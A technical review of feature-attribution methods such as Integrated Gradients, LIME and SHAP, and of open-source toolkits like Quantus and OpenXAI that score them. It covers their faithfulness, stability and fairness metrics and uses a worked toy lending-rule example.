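# Open-source tools for evaluating feature-attribution explanations: which metrics they cover and what they miss

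## Feature attributions and the qualities they are judged on

A feature attribution gives each input to a machine learning model, called a feature, a number for how much it contributed to one particular output. Suppose a bank's model estimates a 0.45 probability that an applicant will repay a loan, compared with 0.70 for a typical applicant. An attribution might divide the difference of −0.25 into −0.30 for existing debts, −0.05 for a short time in the current job, and +0.10 for savings. The applicant can see that debts lowered the estimate most, and the bank can look for features that should not affect the decision.

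Attributions describe the model, so a large negative value for debts means that debts lowered the model's score for this applicant, not that debts make people default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that most attributions support a causal reading only under assumptions about the data that researchers rarely state and that seldom hold.

### Six attribution methods

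An attribution method is the procedure that produces the attribution scores. Six methods recur in work on evaluation. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) packages all six with metrics and datasets, including German Credit, which has 1,000 loan records with 20 features each.

Four of the six use the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes.

- The plain gradient takes these rates themselves as the attribution, so a feature ranks high if a tiny nudge to it would move the output a lot. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the size of the gradient to map which pixels an image classifier responds to.
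- Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's own value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.
- Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature travelled. It can therefore credit a feature whose effect has already levelled off at the actual input, where the plain gradient is close to zero.
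- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times over and averages the gradients of the noisy copies. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed it because gradients can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person.

LIME and SHAP, in their general forms, need only the model's outputs.

- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches random subsets of features off, records what the model returns, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on altered inputs that stay close to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution.
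- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brings in the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output once its value is known. That change depends on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order, which is how the Shapley value of game theory divides a joint payoff among players.

### Baseline values

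Switching a feature "off" requires choosing a value to replace it, because a loan model, for example, needs a number for savings, and no number means "unknown". The replacement, called a baseline, stands in for the feature's absence. It can be zero, the dataset mean or, for images, a black, grey or blurred patch. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, LIME greys out patches of an image, and SHAP averages over values that the missing features might have taken. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by analogy with how people ordinarily blame a cause, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

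The choice of baseline changes the attributions. Sarpong and Commey give a two-feature example in which the model returns the product x1·x2 and the input is (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns everything to x2, because only x2 differs between the baseline and the input. Both results are valid, since each explains the prediction relative to a different baseline.

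Zero is a popular baseline, but a method that multiplies by the distance from zero can never credit a feature whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If the image format encodes black as 0, the ball is never highlighted, even when the classifier has correctly recognised it. Similarly, an applicant with no savings would get an attribution of 0 for savings even if the lack of savings was why the application was rejected.

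### A model with three features

The difficulty of judging attributions already shows up in a model small enough to work out by hand. Three features are each present (1) or absent (0), and the score is

max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3

The function can be read as a crude lending rule, where x1 is a steady job, x2 is a guarantor and x3 is savings. A job or a guarantor adds one point, but having both adds nothing more, so x1 and x2 are redundant with each other. Savings add half a point, so an applicant with all three, x = (1, 1, 1), scores 1.5.

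Now take two candidate attributions for that score:

- A = (1, 0, 0.5)
- B = (0, 0, 1)

A gives the job a full point, the guarantor nothing and savings a half. B gives all the credit to savings.

There is a case for each. Adding the features to an empty application in the order job, guarantor, savings gives A: the job raises the score from 0 to 1, the guarantor changes nothing, and savings raise it to 1.5. Gradient times input can also produce A. The gradient of a maximum goes to the larger input, as Simonyan and colleagues explain for the "max" operations inside image networks, and at a tie, a program that picks the first input returns exactly A. A's three values also add up to the full score. The objection to A is that it gives the job all the credit for a point that the guarantor could equally have earned, since the two play identical parts in the rule.

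B at least treats the job and the guarantor alike. Losing only one of them leaves the applicant's score at 1.5, while losing only the savings lowers it. If the applicant is compared with someone who has only a guarantor, a baseline of (0, 1, 0), Integrated Gradients and SHAP both return (0, 0, 0.5), which becomes B when rescaled to sum to 1. But B also makes the job and the guarantor look irrelevant, even though an applicant who lost both would drop from 1.5 to 0.5.

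A natural response is to split the shared point equally. SHAP does so with a baseline of zero and returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), since the job comes before the guarantor in half of the possible orders. Integrated Gradients cannot be applied directly, because x1 and x2 are tied along the whole line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) and the gradient of the maximum is undefined at a tie. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the method's attributions for models with maximums match those for smooth approximations of the same models, and a smooth approximation gives each tied feature half. The two methods can disagree on other models. For min(x1, x2) with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit, while Shapley averaging gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues,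 who constructed the example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

Even when the formula is known, it is not obvious whether A or B is the better explanation, and A scores higher on some tests of faithfulness while B scores higher on others.

### Why a plausible explanation is not enough

Real models usually have no readable formula, and for most of them nobody knows the right attribution. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), who present a toolkit for evaluating explanations in *Quantus*, note that there is also no agreed definition of a correct explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or from side effects of altering the data, so they designed Integrated Gradients from mathematical axioms.

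Many researchers have taken the shortcut of only looking at an explanation and asking whether it makes sense. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, and found that 33% evaluated their method only with anecdotal examples.

This shortcut measures plausibility, meaning how convincing the explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because a sensible-looking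 highlight would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answer.

Readers can just as easily reject a faithful explanation because it looks implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the model could easily have learned it as a shortcut. A reader relying on common sense might have rejected the explanation, when the fault lay in the data and the classifier. Human knowledge was useful here for rejecting the model, but only on the assumption that the explanation was faithful.

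Perfect faithfulness is an unrealistic standard because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. A determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation and the model disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because each available test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

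### Qualities and metrics

A quality is a property that an explanation should have, and a metric is one way to quantify it. Faithfulness, for example, is a quality with many metrics. One metric deletes a single feature and compares the change in output with that feature's attribution. Another deletes features one after another in order of importance and tracks how fast the output falls. These metrics can disagree, so a good score on one is evidence of faithfulness but not proof. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties separately from their catalogue of evaluation methods, and recommend using several methods together.

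The qualities and kinds of test that matter most for open-source tools are these:

| Term | Question | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How accurately does the attribution represent what the model does? | Fidelity, correctness, descriptive accuracy |
| Stability | How little does the attribution change when the input changes slightly and the model's output stays about the same? | Robustness, continuity |
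| Explanation fairness | Are the attributions equally good for different groups of people? | Fairness |
| Complexity | How many features does the attribution rely on? Fewer is usually better. | Compactness |
| Localisation | Do the large values fall inside a region of interest, such as a box around the object in a photograph? | Alignment with annotations |
| Randomisation tests | Does the attribution change when a tester scrambles the model's parameters or the training labels? | Sanity checks |
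| Axiom checks | Does the attribution obey a stated mathematical rule, for instance that its values add up to the change in output from the baseline? | Axiomatic metrics |

Several of these names are ambiguous. "Robustness" usually means stability, but Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the terms used in connection with faithfulness. One argument for linking the two is that if a model treats two similar inputs in the same way, its reasoning is presumably the same for both, so explanations that differ must be wrong about at least one of them. The argument fails when the reasoning actually differs, which is a good reason to score stability separately. "Complexity" is easily confused with what Nauta and colleagues call covariate complexity, which concerns whether people can understand the features themselves, however few of them the attribution uses.

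"Fairness" is the name most likely to mislead. Agarwal and colleagues average a faithfulness or stability metric separately for a majority and a minority group, such as men and women, and count a large gap between the two averages as unfair. A bank's model could turn women down unjustly and still score perfectly if its explanations were as faithful for women as for men. Any weakness in the underlying metric also affects the fairness score.

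Localisation is closer to plausibility than its place in evaluation toolkits suggests. Localisation metrics give high scores to attributions that highlight the region where a person expects the evidence to be. Sarpong and Commey warn that a method can score perfectly while misrepresenting a model that relies on something outside that region. Sundararajan and colleagues found a mild case in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. If the classifier was using the leaf as a clue, a localisation metric would penalise an accurate attribution.

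## Which qualities the open-source tools measure

Several open-source toolkits already contain metrics for evaluating attributions, so few people need to program their own. Some are also benchmarks, which add fixed datasets, trained models and published comparisons. Nearly all the toolkits measure faithfulness in some form, but coverage of other qualities is patchier and depends on the tool, and even the version.

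### Seventeen toolkits and twelve criteria

The usual starting point is the toolkit inventory by Le, Nauta and colleagues in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023). On 1 December 2022 they searched GitHub for "explainable AI evaluation" and "XAI evaluation", using the common abbreviation, and found 48 repositories. They dropped those with neither a paper nor an adequate README, and added others from web searches and the programme of NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference. They then removed anything without an evaluation metric, which left 17 toolkits. Twelve exist mainly to evaluate explanations. The other five (Captum, AIX360, InterpretDL, Shapash and Doctor XAvIer) mainly generate explanations but include a few metrics.

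They describe their search as only semi-systematic, and it missed some tools, including TorchRay and LEAF. Hedström and colleagues had already compared Quantus with TorchRay, an image library with a single localisation metric. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) discuss LEAF, a small toolkit that works only with LIME and SHAP, in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*.

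Le and colleagues found 86 metrics in the 17 toolkits, and two annotators labelled each metric with the qualities it tests. For the labels they used the Co-12 criteria, the twelve properties from Nauta and colleagues' earlier review. Seven of the twelve had at least one metric in at least one toolkit:

- Correctness: does the explanation reflect what the model does? This is faithfulness under another name.
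- Completeness: how much of the model's behaviour does the explanation cover?
- Consistency: does the same input always get the same explanation?
- Continuity: do similar inputs get similar explanations? This is stability.
- Contrastivity: does the explanation help to show why the model gave this output and not another?
- Compactness: how short is the explanation?
- Coherence: does the explanation fit what people already know or expect? This is plausibility.

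No toolkit had a metric for the other five qualities: covariate complexity (how complicated the features in the explanation and their interactions are), composition (the explanation's format and structure), confidence (whether it comes with probabilities), context (whether it suits a particular user's needs) and controllability (how far the user can interact with it).

Quantus had the widest coverage, with metrics for six of the seven criteria. The exception was consistency, which only XAI-Eval tested. XAI-Eval is a small project that grew out of work on explanations for histopathology images. Eight toolkits covered only one criterion, and for five of them it was correctness.

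The toolkits' support for data types was just as concentrated. Eleven toolkits supported images and nine supported tables, while graphs and time series had one toolkit each. For explanations that are plain feature scores, Le and colleagues counted 16 correctness metrics that apply to images, 14 to tables, three to text and none to graphs.

Even when a metric makes sense for tables, its implementation may be written for images. Pereira and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and a simple ablation method on 32 tabular datasets. One of their metrics, Selectivity, removes features from most to least important and tracks how quickly the prediction falls, which makes sense for both tables and images. But the Quantus implementation requires image input, so they had to reshape every row into a four-dimensional array and treat each feature as a pixel.

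They also left out three of Quantus's six metric categories. Tabular data has no regions for a localisation metric to check, randomisation tests are mostly useful for deep networks, and axiom checks often suit only particular attribution methods. Someone evaluating explanations of a lending model can therefore use considerably fewer metrics than are available.

### What the survey's count gets wrong

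Quantus, the best of the toolkits, covered six of the twelve criteria, and six of the eight that a computer can test. Le and colleagues think that controllability, confidence and context may suit user studies better than automatic metrics. *Unifying VXAI*, a later review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), drops those three and composition from its list of criteria, mostly because they concern how software presents an explanation or because no automatic measure exists for them. Of the five gaps, a programmer could plausibly fill only covariate complexity.

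In another respect, the count is too generous. Le and colleagues did not include explanation fairness among their twelve criteria, so their survey doesn't record which toolkits measure it. For example, OpenXAI, the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, compares the quality of explanations between groups such as men and women, but the survey lists only its eleven faithfulness and stability metrics.

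The same thing happened with GraphXAI, a toolkit for models that work on graphs such as molecules. Two of its metrics, GEGF and GECF, are named after group fairness and counterfactual fairness. The annotators filed GEGF under completeness and GECF under continuity, the closest Co-12 properties. Someone using the survey to choose a tool would not learn that any of the 17 dealt with fairness.

The fairness score in OpenXAI is the gap between two averages of another metric, such as faithfulness or stability. One could therefore defend leaving fairness out, since it can be seen as a way of reporting those metrics rather than a separate quality. But a toolkit that returns only one overall average will hide the gap unless the user looks for it.

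### The tools since 2022

Quantus has grown most visibly, from the 27 metrics that Hedström and colleagues counted in their 2023 paper to 37 now. Pereira and colleagues reprinted the count of 27 in May 2026, when it was already out of date. Quantus now has 12 metrics for faithfulness (up from nine), eight for stability (up from four), seven for localisation (up from six) and four randomisation tests (up from two). It still has three metrics each for complexity and axioms.

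The table compares Quantus with six other tools. The release column is current to October 2026 for Quantus and, for the other tools, to late 2022, when Le and colleagues examined the toolkits.

| Tool | Faithfulness | Stability | Explanation fairness | Other qualities | Data | Newest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 12 metrics | 8 metrics | None | Localisation (7), randomisation (4), complexity (3), axioms (3) | Images, tables, time series | 0.6.0 (July 2025) |
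| OpenXAI | 8 metrics | 3 metrics | Compares scores between two groups | None | Tables | No numbered release |
| Captum | 1 metric | 1 metric | None | None | Images, tables | 0.5.0 |
| AIX360 | 2 metrics | None | None | None | Images, tables | 0.2.1 |
| InterpretDL | Infidelity and several deletion tests | None | None | Localisation | Mainly images | 2.4.1 |
| Shapash | None | 1 metric | None | Complexity (1), agreement between attribution methods (1) | Tables | 2.2.0 |
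| GraphXAI | 1 metric | 1 metric | 2 related metrics | Agreement with a known explanation (1) | Graphs | No numbered release |

The number of metrics counted under each quality depends partly on who classifies them. Infidelity, for example, compares the change in output that an attribution implies with the actual change when the input is altered. Hedström and colleagues class it as a faithfulness metric, which fits the definition of faithfulness well, but Le and colleagues put it under continuity (stability). Captum's two metrics therefore count as one faithfulness metric and one stability metric in the first classification, and as two stability metrics in the second. A shared name also doesn't guarantee the same result. Le and colleagues got very different values when they ran infidelity in three toolkits.

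Many of the 17 toolkits already looked neglected in 2022. Le and colleagues scored maintenance out of five, with two points for more than three commits on more than three days, two for a commit in the previous six months, and one for a numbered release. Doctor XAvIer, XAI-Eval and ExPMRC, which covers reading comprehension, scored zero. BAM, PhE-Eval, Safari and XAI-Bench scored two, so each had either a sparse commit history or no commits in the previous six months, and none had a release. The general explanation libraries Captum, AIX360, InterpretDL and Shapash all scored five. Three of them also had far more GitHub stars than any of the evaluation toolkits. Captum had about 3,600, Shapash 2,100 and AIX360 1,200, compared with 271 for Quantus and 121 for OpenXAI.

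Quantus also scored five, but its development has slowed since. Hedström and colleagues released version 0.6.0 on 21 July 2025, and it was still the newest version in October 2026. The repository, *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus*, had no code changes between that release and December 2025. This could be a pause, because Quantus has had a long gap between releases before. Version 0.5.3 was already the newest on its *Releases* page in May 2024, more than a year before 0.6.0 came out.

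The project still describes itself as "under active development", but that is hard to reconcile with its record. The installation notes only go up to Python 3.11, which was released in 2022. The developers promised Le and colleagues that support for text would come next, and more than three years later the project page still lists "NLP next up!" among its highlights.

People still use Quantus. It had 1,385 downloads in one recent month, including those from automated testing. About 59% of a recent quarter's downloads were of version 0.6.0, but about 2% were of version 0.2.2, which has far fewer metrics. Two papers that both evaluate robustness "with Quantus" may have had different metrics to choose from, which is a good reason to report the version number.

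The survey's 17 toolkits do not include M4, BEExAI, xai_evals (a different project from XAI-Eval), ExplainBench or XAI-Units, nor the language-model libraries ferret, Inseq and Interpreto. Quantus comes without datasets, so users bring their own model and data. When an attribution scores badly, they cannot easily tell whether the attribution method is at fault or the model has learned something odd. The newer *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies models whose behaviour its developers know in advance, similar to unit tests for ordinary code, so a bad score counts against the attribution method. It also covers a wider range of models than OpenXAI, which offers logistic regression and small neural networks for tabular data, by including image networks and large language models. However, a method can pass every test on these models and still do badly on a model trained for a real task.

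### OpenXAI's criticism of Quantus

Agarwal and colleagues presented OpenXAI partly as a fix for weaknesses in Quantus. They called Quantus's stability metrics "somewhat outdated" because newer ones had superseded them, and pointed out that it had no fairness metrics.

The newer metrics were Relative Input Stability, Relative Representation Stability and Relative Output Stability. They measure how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, divided by the change in the input, the model's internal representation of it, or the model's output, respectively. Quantus 0.3.1, the version Le and colleagues examined, lacked these metrics but had older ones such as the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity. The description of version 0.4.0 on PyPI, the Python package index, includes the relative metrics, and they are still in the current version, so this part of the criticism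 no longer applies.

The claim that the older metrics had been overtaken was also somewhat overstated from the start. It rested on a workshop paper whose seven authors all worked on OpenXAI, and other researchers have not treated the matter as settled. In 2026, Pereira and colleagues chose two stability metrics from Quantus, Average Sensitivity and Max-Sensitivity, which date from 2019, even though the relative stability metrics were available.

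OpenXAI's list of metrics does not cover all the popular faithfulness and stability metrics in Quantus, although Agarwal and colleagues also wrote that OpenXAI subsumes them. It has no equivalent of infidelity, for instance, and none of the older stability metrics. Unlike Quantus, it provides a benchmark around the metrics, with seven real-world datasets, a generator for synthetic ones, trained models and public leaderboards.

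Quantus still has no fairness category, and its six categories are the same as in 2023. Users can easily fill this gap if they know which group each input belongs to, because metrics such as Relative Input Stability return a list of separate scores by default instead of one average. A bank could average the scores for men and women separately and subtract one average from the other, which is all that OpenXAI's fairness comparison does.

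OpenXAI's first version advertised 22 metrics, while the abstract of a later version gives eleven, probably because the method of counting changed. The later paper describes eight faithfulness metrics, three stability metrics, and a fairness comparison that users can apply to any of them. Counting the fairness version of each metric separately doubles the total from eleven to 22. One passage in the later paper still has "twenty-two", which suggests that Agarwal and colleagues changed how they counted and missed a sentence. Eleven is the better count, since comparing two groups does not require a new metric.

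### What the research literature has that the tools lack

Le and colleagues looked only at metrics already in a toolkit. Dembinsky and colleagues started from the research literature, going through 1,459 papers, up to January 2025, and keeping 362 that proposed an original metric or a variant of one. These contained more than 400 metrics, many of which differed only in their settings or datasets, so the reviewers merged them into 41 groups. Of these, 25 apply to feature attributions. The rest are for other kinds of explanation, such as counterfactual examples ("the bank would have approved the loan if the debts had been 2,000 lower").

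The literature focuses on faithfulness as heavily as the toolkits do. Of the 41 groups, 18 measure it directly and three more do so in part, while two measure consistency and one measures efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues caution against reading too much into such counts, since one strong metric can be more valuable than several weak ones. The variety of faithfulness metrics also suggests that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

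The toolkits cover the most popular ideas well. The three most common are comparisons with a known or human-annotated explanation (119 papers), tests that remove features in order of importance (75) and measures of an explanation's size (51). Quantus has metrics of all three kinds, but those of the first kind include its seven localisation metrics, which tend to give plausible explanations higher scores.

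The gaps are in less popular but quite practical tests. Neither Quantus nor OpenXAI has a metric for any of the following:

- Repeatability. LIME relies on random samples, so running it twice on one application can produce two different attributions. A bank might want to know how different before it sends one of them to a customer.
- Sensitivity to settings. An attribution may also change with choices such as the number of samples, which the person reading it never sees.
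- Running time, which 34 papers propose to measure.
- Retraining. Ten papers test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest, training the model again and checking how much worse it performs.

Quantus has a metric called Consistency, but it measures whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, rather than repeatability. Smaller toolkits fill some of the gaps. XAI-Eval tests repeatability, Compare-xAI measures how running time grows with input size, and XAI-Bench includes a retraining test. But when Le and colleagues checked, these three had 2, 7 and 32 stars on GitHub, respectively, and XAI-Eval and XAI-Bench had poor maintenance scores.

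Dembinsky and colleagues also sort the 41 groups by the access each needs, which matters as much to a user as the quality it measures. Thirteen need only the explanation and the input, another 13 need to observe the model, seven alter the input, six alter the model itself, and two need a specially built setting in which the right explanation is known. A bank that rents its model from a vendor can send in altered applications but cannot scramble the model's parameters, so it cannot run most of the randomisation tests in Quantus. It loses even more of OpenXAI, where it can use only four of the eleven metrics, because six compare an attribution with a known right answer, which the bank does not have, and Relative Representation Stability needs the model's internal values.

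None of the 41 groups covers fairness. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded it because they consider it a property of the model's behaviour, not of the explanation. This is true of the fairness of a model's decisions, but it does not apply to the comparison in OpenXAI, for which neither review has a category.

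## Faithfulness tested by removing or changing features

Most faithfulness metrics assume that if an attribution correctly identifies the features that matter, changing those features should change the model's output. Most of these tests need only the model's outputs, so they also work on a model accessed only through an API.

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions, largest first.
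2. Remove or perturb some of them. Removing a feature means replacing it with a baseline value or, in text, deleting the word.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record how far its score has moved. For a classifier, the score is usually the probability of the class that the model originally predicted.
4. Repeat with other sets of features and combine the results into one number, usually an average.

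The same steps work for both images and text: *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applies one set of faithfulness metrics to models of both kinds. But metrics can differ at each step. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight published metrics in a common notation and shows that they differ in which altered inputs they use, which model response counts in the attribution's favour, and how they combine the results.

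In the formulas below, f(x) is the score for the original input, S is any set of features, and Sk is the set of the k highest-ranked features. f(x without S) is the score after removing the features in S, and f(only S) is the score after removing all other features.

### Deletion and insertion curves

An early version of the test, pixel flipping, was designed for black-and-white images. The tester flips the highest-ranked pixel from black to white or the reverse, then the next one, and tracks how fast the classifier's score falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to colour photographs. They replaced regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant region, and summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

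AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [f(x) − f(x without Sk)]

L is the number of regions removed. Each term is the total drop in the score after k regions are removed, so AOPC is high if the score falls early and stays low. Samek and colleagues removed 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, because they cared only about how a method ordered the most relevant regions. They used 5,040 images per dataset and repeated the random replacement ten times. Two such configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

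Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a pair of metrics that is now in wide use for images. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and measures the area under the curve of the remaining score. Insertion starts from an image with everything removed and restores the pixels in the same order:

deletion = average of f(x without Sk) over all steps (lower is better)

insertion = average of f(only Sk) over all steps (higher is better)

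When deletion and AOPC use the same steps and replacement values, AOPC equals f(x) minus the deletion score, so both metrics rank attributions for an image in the same order.

Insertion can give a different ranking from deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion begins at the original image, so its early steps test the model on similar images, whereas insertion begins at a blank or blurred image that is nothing like the original. It also finds that sharp maps do well on deletion, while more spread-out maps do well on insertion because they restore useful secondary information along the way. The early steps matter most for both scores, according to *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021).

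Studies also differ in how much of the curve they measure. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions some that stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, so two published deletion scores may not cover the same part of the pixel ranking.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and prediction gaps

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, has a simpler version of the test that needs only one set of words. The k highest-ranked words form a "rationale", and two metrics evaluate it:

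comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without Sk) (higher is better)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only Sk) (lower is better)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction drops without the words the explanation highlights, and sufficiency measures how much it drops with only those words. A high sufficiency score therefore means that the words were *not* sufficient, so "sufficiency gap" would be a clearer name.

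Both metrics require a value for k. In ERASER, k is the average length of the rationales that people marked in each dataset. A variant averages the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which avoids relying on a single cut-off.

The ERASER results include random attributions as a baseline. On film reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for randomly ranked words. The results also show two metrics ranking the same pair of methods differently. The plain gradient scored better than attention weights (which control how strongly the network draws on each word) on comprehensiveness, by 0.142 to 0.129, but worse on the sufficiency gap, where lower is better, by 0.112 to 0.097. The gap can be negative. On a reading comprehension dataset, LIME's was −0.079, meaning that the model was more confident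 with the selected words alone than with the whole text.

OpenXAI has a similar pair of metrics for tables, but they add noise to features instead of removing them. They are the Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI) and the Prediction Gap on Unimportant features (PGU):

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise on Sk)| (higher is better)

PGU = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise on all features outside Sk)| (lower is better)

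The noise is small and normally distributed. Agarwal and colleagues report the area under the curve over all values of k. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a rise in the score counts as much as a fall, whereas in comprehensiveness a rise counts against the attribution.

Using small noise changes what the metric measures. In a linear model, noise on a feature moves the output in proportion to the feature's coefficient, whatever the applicant's value. SHAP multiplies the coefficient by the applicant's distance from the average, so it gives an important feature almost no attribution if the applicant is average on it. Agarwal and colleagues tested SHAP and the plain gradient on a logistic regression model for HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset. The gradient had a PGI of 0.076, while SHAP had 0.045, barely above the 0.039 for random attributions. This shows that SHAP and PGI measure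 different things, not that SHAP's explanations were nearly random.

### Scoring the two attributions of the lending rule

The lending rule from earlier, max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3, shows how these metrics can reach opposite verdicts. The applicant has a job, a guarantor and savings, and scores 1.5. Attribution A, (1, 0, 0.5), ranks the job highest, and attribution B, (0, 0, 1), ranks savings highest. Take only the top feature of each, with zero as the baseline:

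- For A, removing the job leaves the score at 1.5, because the guarantor earns the same point. Comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only the job gives a score of 1, so the sufficiency gap is 0.5.
- For B, removing the savings lowers the score to 1, so comprehensiveness is 0.5. Keeping only the savings gives a score of 0.5, so the sufficiency gap is 1.0.

B is better on comprehensiveness and A is better on sufficiency. Following the whole ranking does not resolve the disagreement, because deletion and insertion split in the same way:

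| Metric | Better score | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (top feature) | Higher | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Sufficiency gap (top feature) | Lower | 0.5 | 1.0 | A |
| Area under the deletion curve | Lower | 1.08 | 0.92 | B |
| Area under the insertion curve | Higher | 1.08 | 0.92 | A |

Because the job and the guarantor are redundant, removing either one alone makes it look useless, while tests that start from an empty application and add features make whichever of the two is added first look essential.

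Even when two features are chosen instead of one, no ranking can be best on both metrics. The pair with the highest comprehensiveness is the job and the guarantor, because removing both lowers the model's output by a full point. The pair with the smallest sufficiency gap is savings plus either the job or the guarantor, which keeps the output at the full 1.5.

PGI cannot distinguish A from B if the features can vary continuously. Noise on the job can raise the score but not lower it, because the guarantor keeps the maximum at 1 or above. Noise on savings can move the score in either direction, but only half as far, so the average size of the change is exactly the same for both features.

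Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not measurement errors. An attribution leaves open whether its top features were necessary for the output or enough to produce it, so a metric has to test for one or the other, and the right choice depends on the explanation's purpose. Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. The official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but it does not prescribe one method for selecting the reasons. A lender therefore has to justify its choice of metric and cannot simply accept a toolkit's default.

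### Metrics that use the size of the attributions

The metrics described so far use only the order of the features. The attributions (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0.98, 0.02, 0) get identical scores, although the second feature matters far more in the first than in the second. Other metrics compare the attribution values themselves with the model's response.

**Faithfulness correlation** comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. It takes random sets of features, all of the same size, and compares the total attribution of each set with the drop in the score when the set is removed:

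faithfulness correlation = corr(sum of φi for all i in S, f(x) − f(x without S))

Here φi is the attribution of feature i, and corr is the Pearson correlation across the sampled sets. A value of 1 means that the drop increases linearly with the total attribution. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate, since there are usually too many possible sets to test them all. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes the AIX360 toolkit, whose faithfulness metric is the special case where each set contains a single feature.

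The number of features removed at once can reverse the result. In the lending rule, removing the features one at a time gives drops of 0, 0 and 0.5. B's values are proportional to these drops, so its correlation is 1, while A's is 0. When features are removed in pairs, the drop is 1 for the job and guarantor together and 0.5 for each of the other pairs. B's total attributions for the same pairs are 0, 1 and 1, so its correlation falls to −1, while A's stays at 0. SHAP's equal split, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has no score in either case, because its totals are all equal and correlation is undefined for constant values.

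**Sensitivity-n** makes the dependence on set size explicit. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as a property that an attribution has if its values add up exactly to the drop in the score for every set of n features:

sum of φi for all i in S = f(x) − f(x without S), for every S with n features

For the lending rule, sensitivity-1 requires the attribution (0, 0, 0.5), and sensitivity-2 requires (0.5, 0.5, 0). Sensitivity-3 requires the values to add up to 1.5, but those two attributions add up to 0.5 and 1. No attribution can satisfy even two of the three conditions, because one number per feature is not enough to describe how the features act together. The same paper proves a more general result. The methods it analyses, including Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only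 if the model behaves linearly.

Because exact equality cannot be achieved, the paper measures the correlation between the two sides of the equation, using 100 random sets of features for each set size n. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the model's output, was best at finding the few most important features. Integrated Gradients was better at capturing the joint effect of larger groups. A user therefore learns more from a curve over several values of n than from a single faithfulness correlation at one arbitrary set size.

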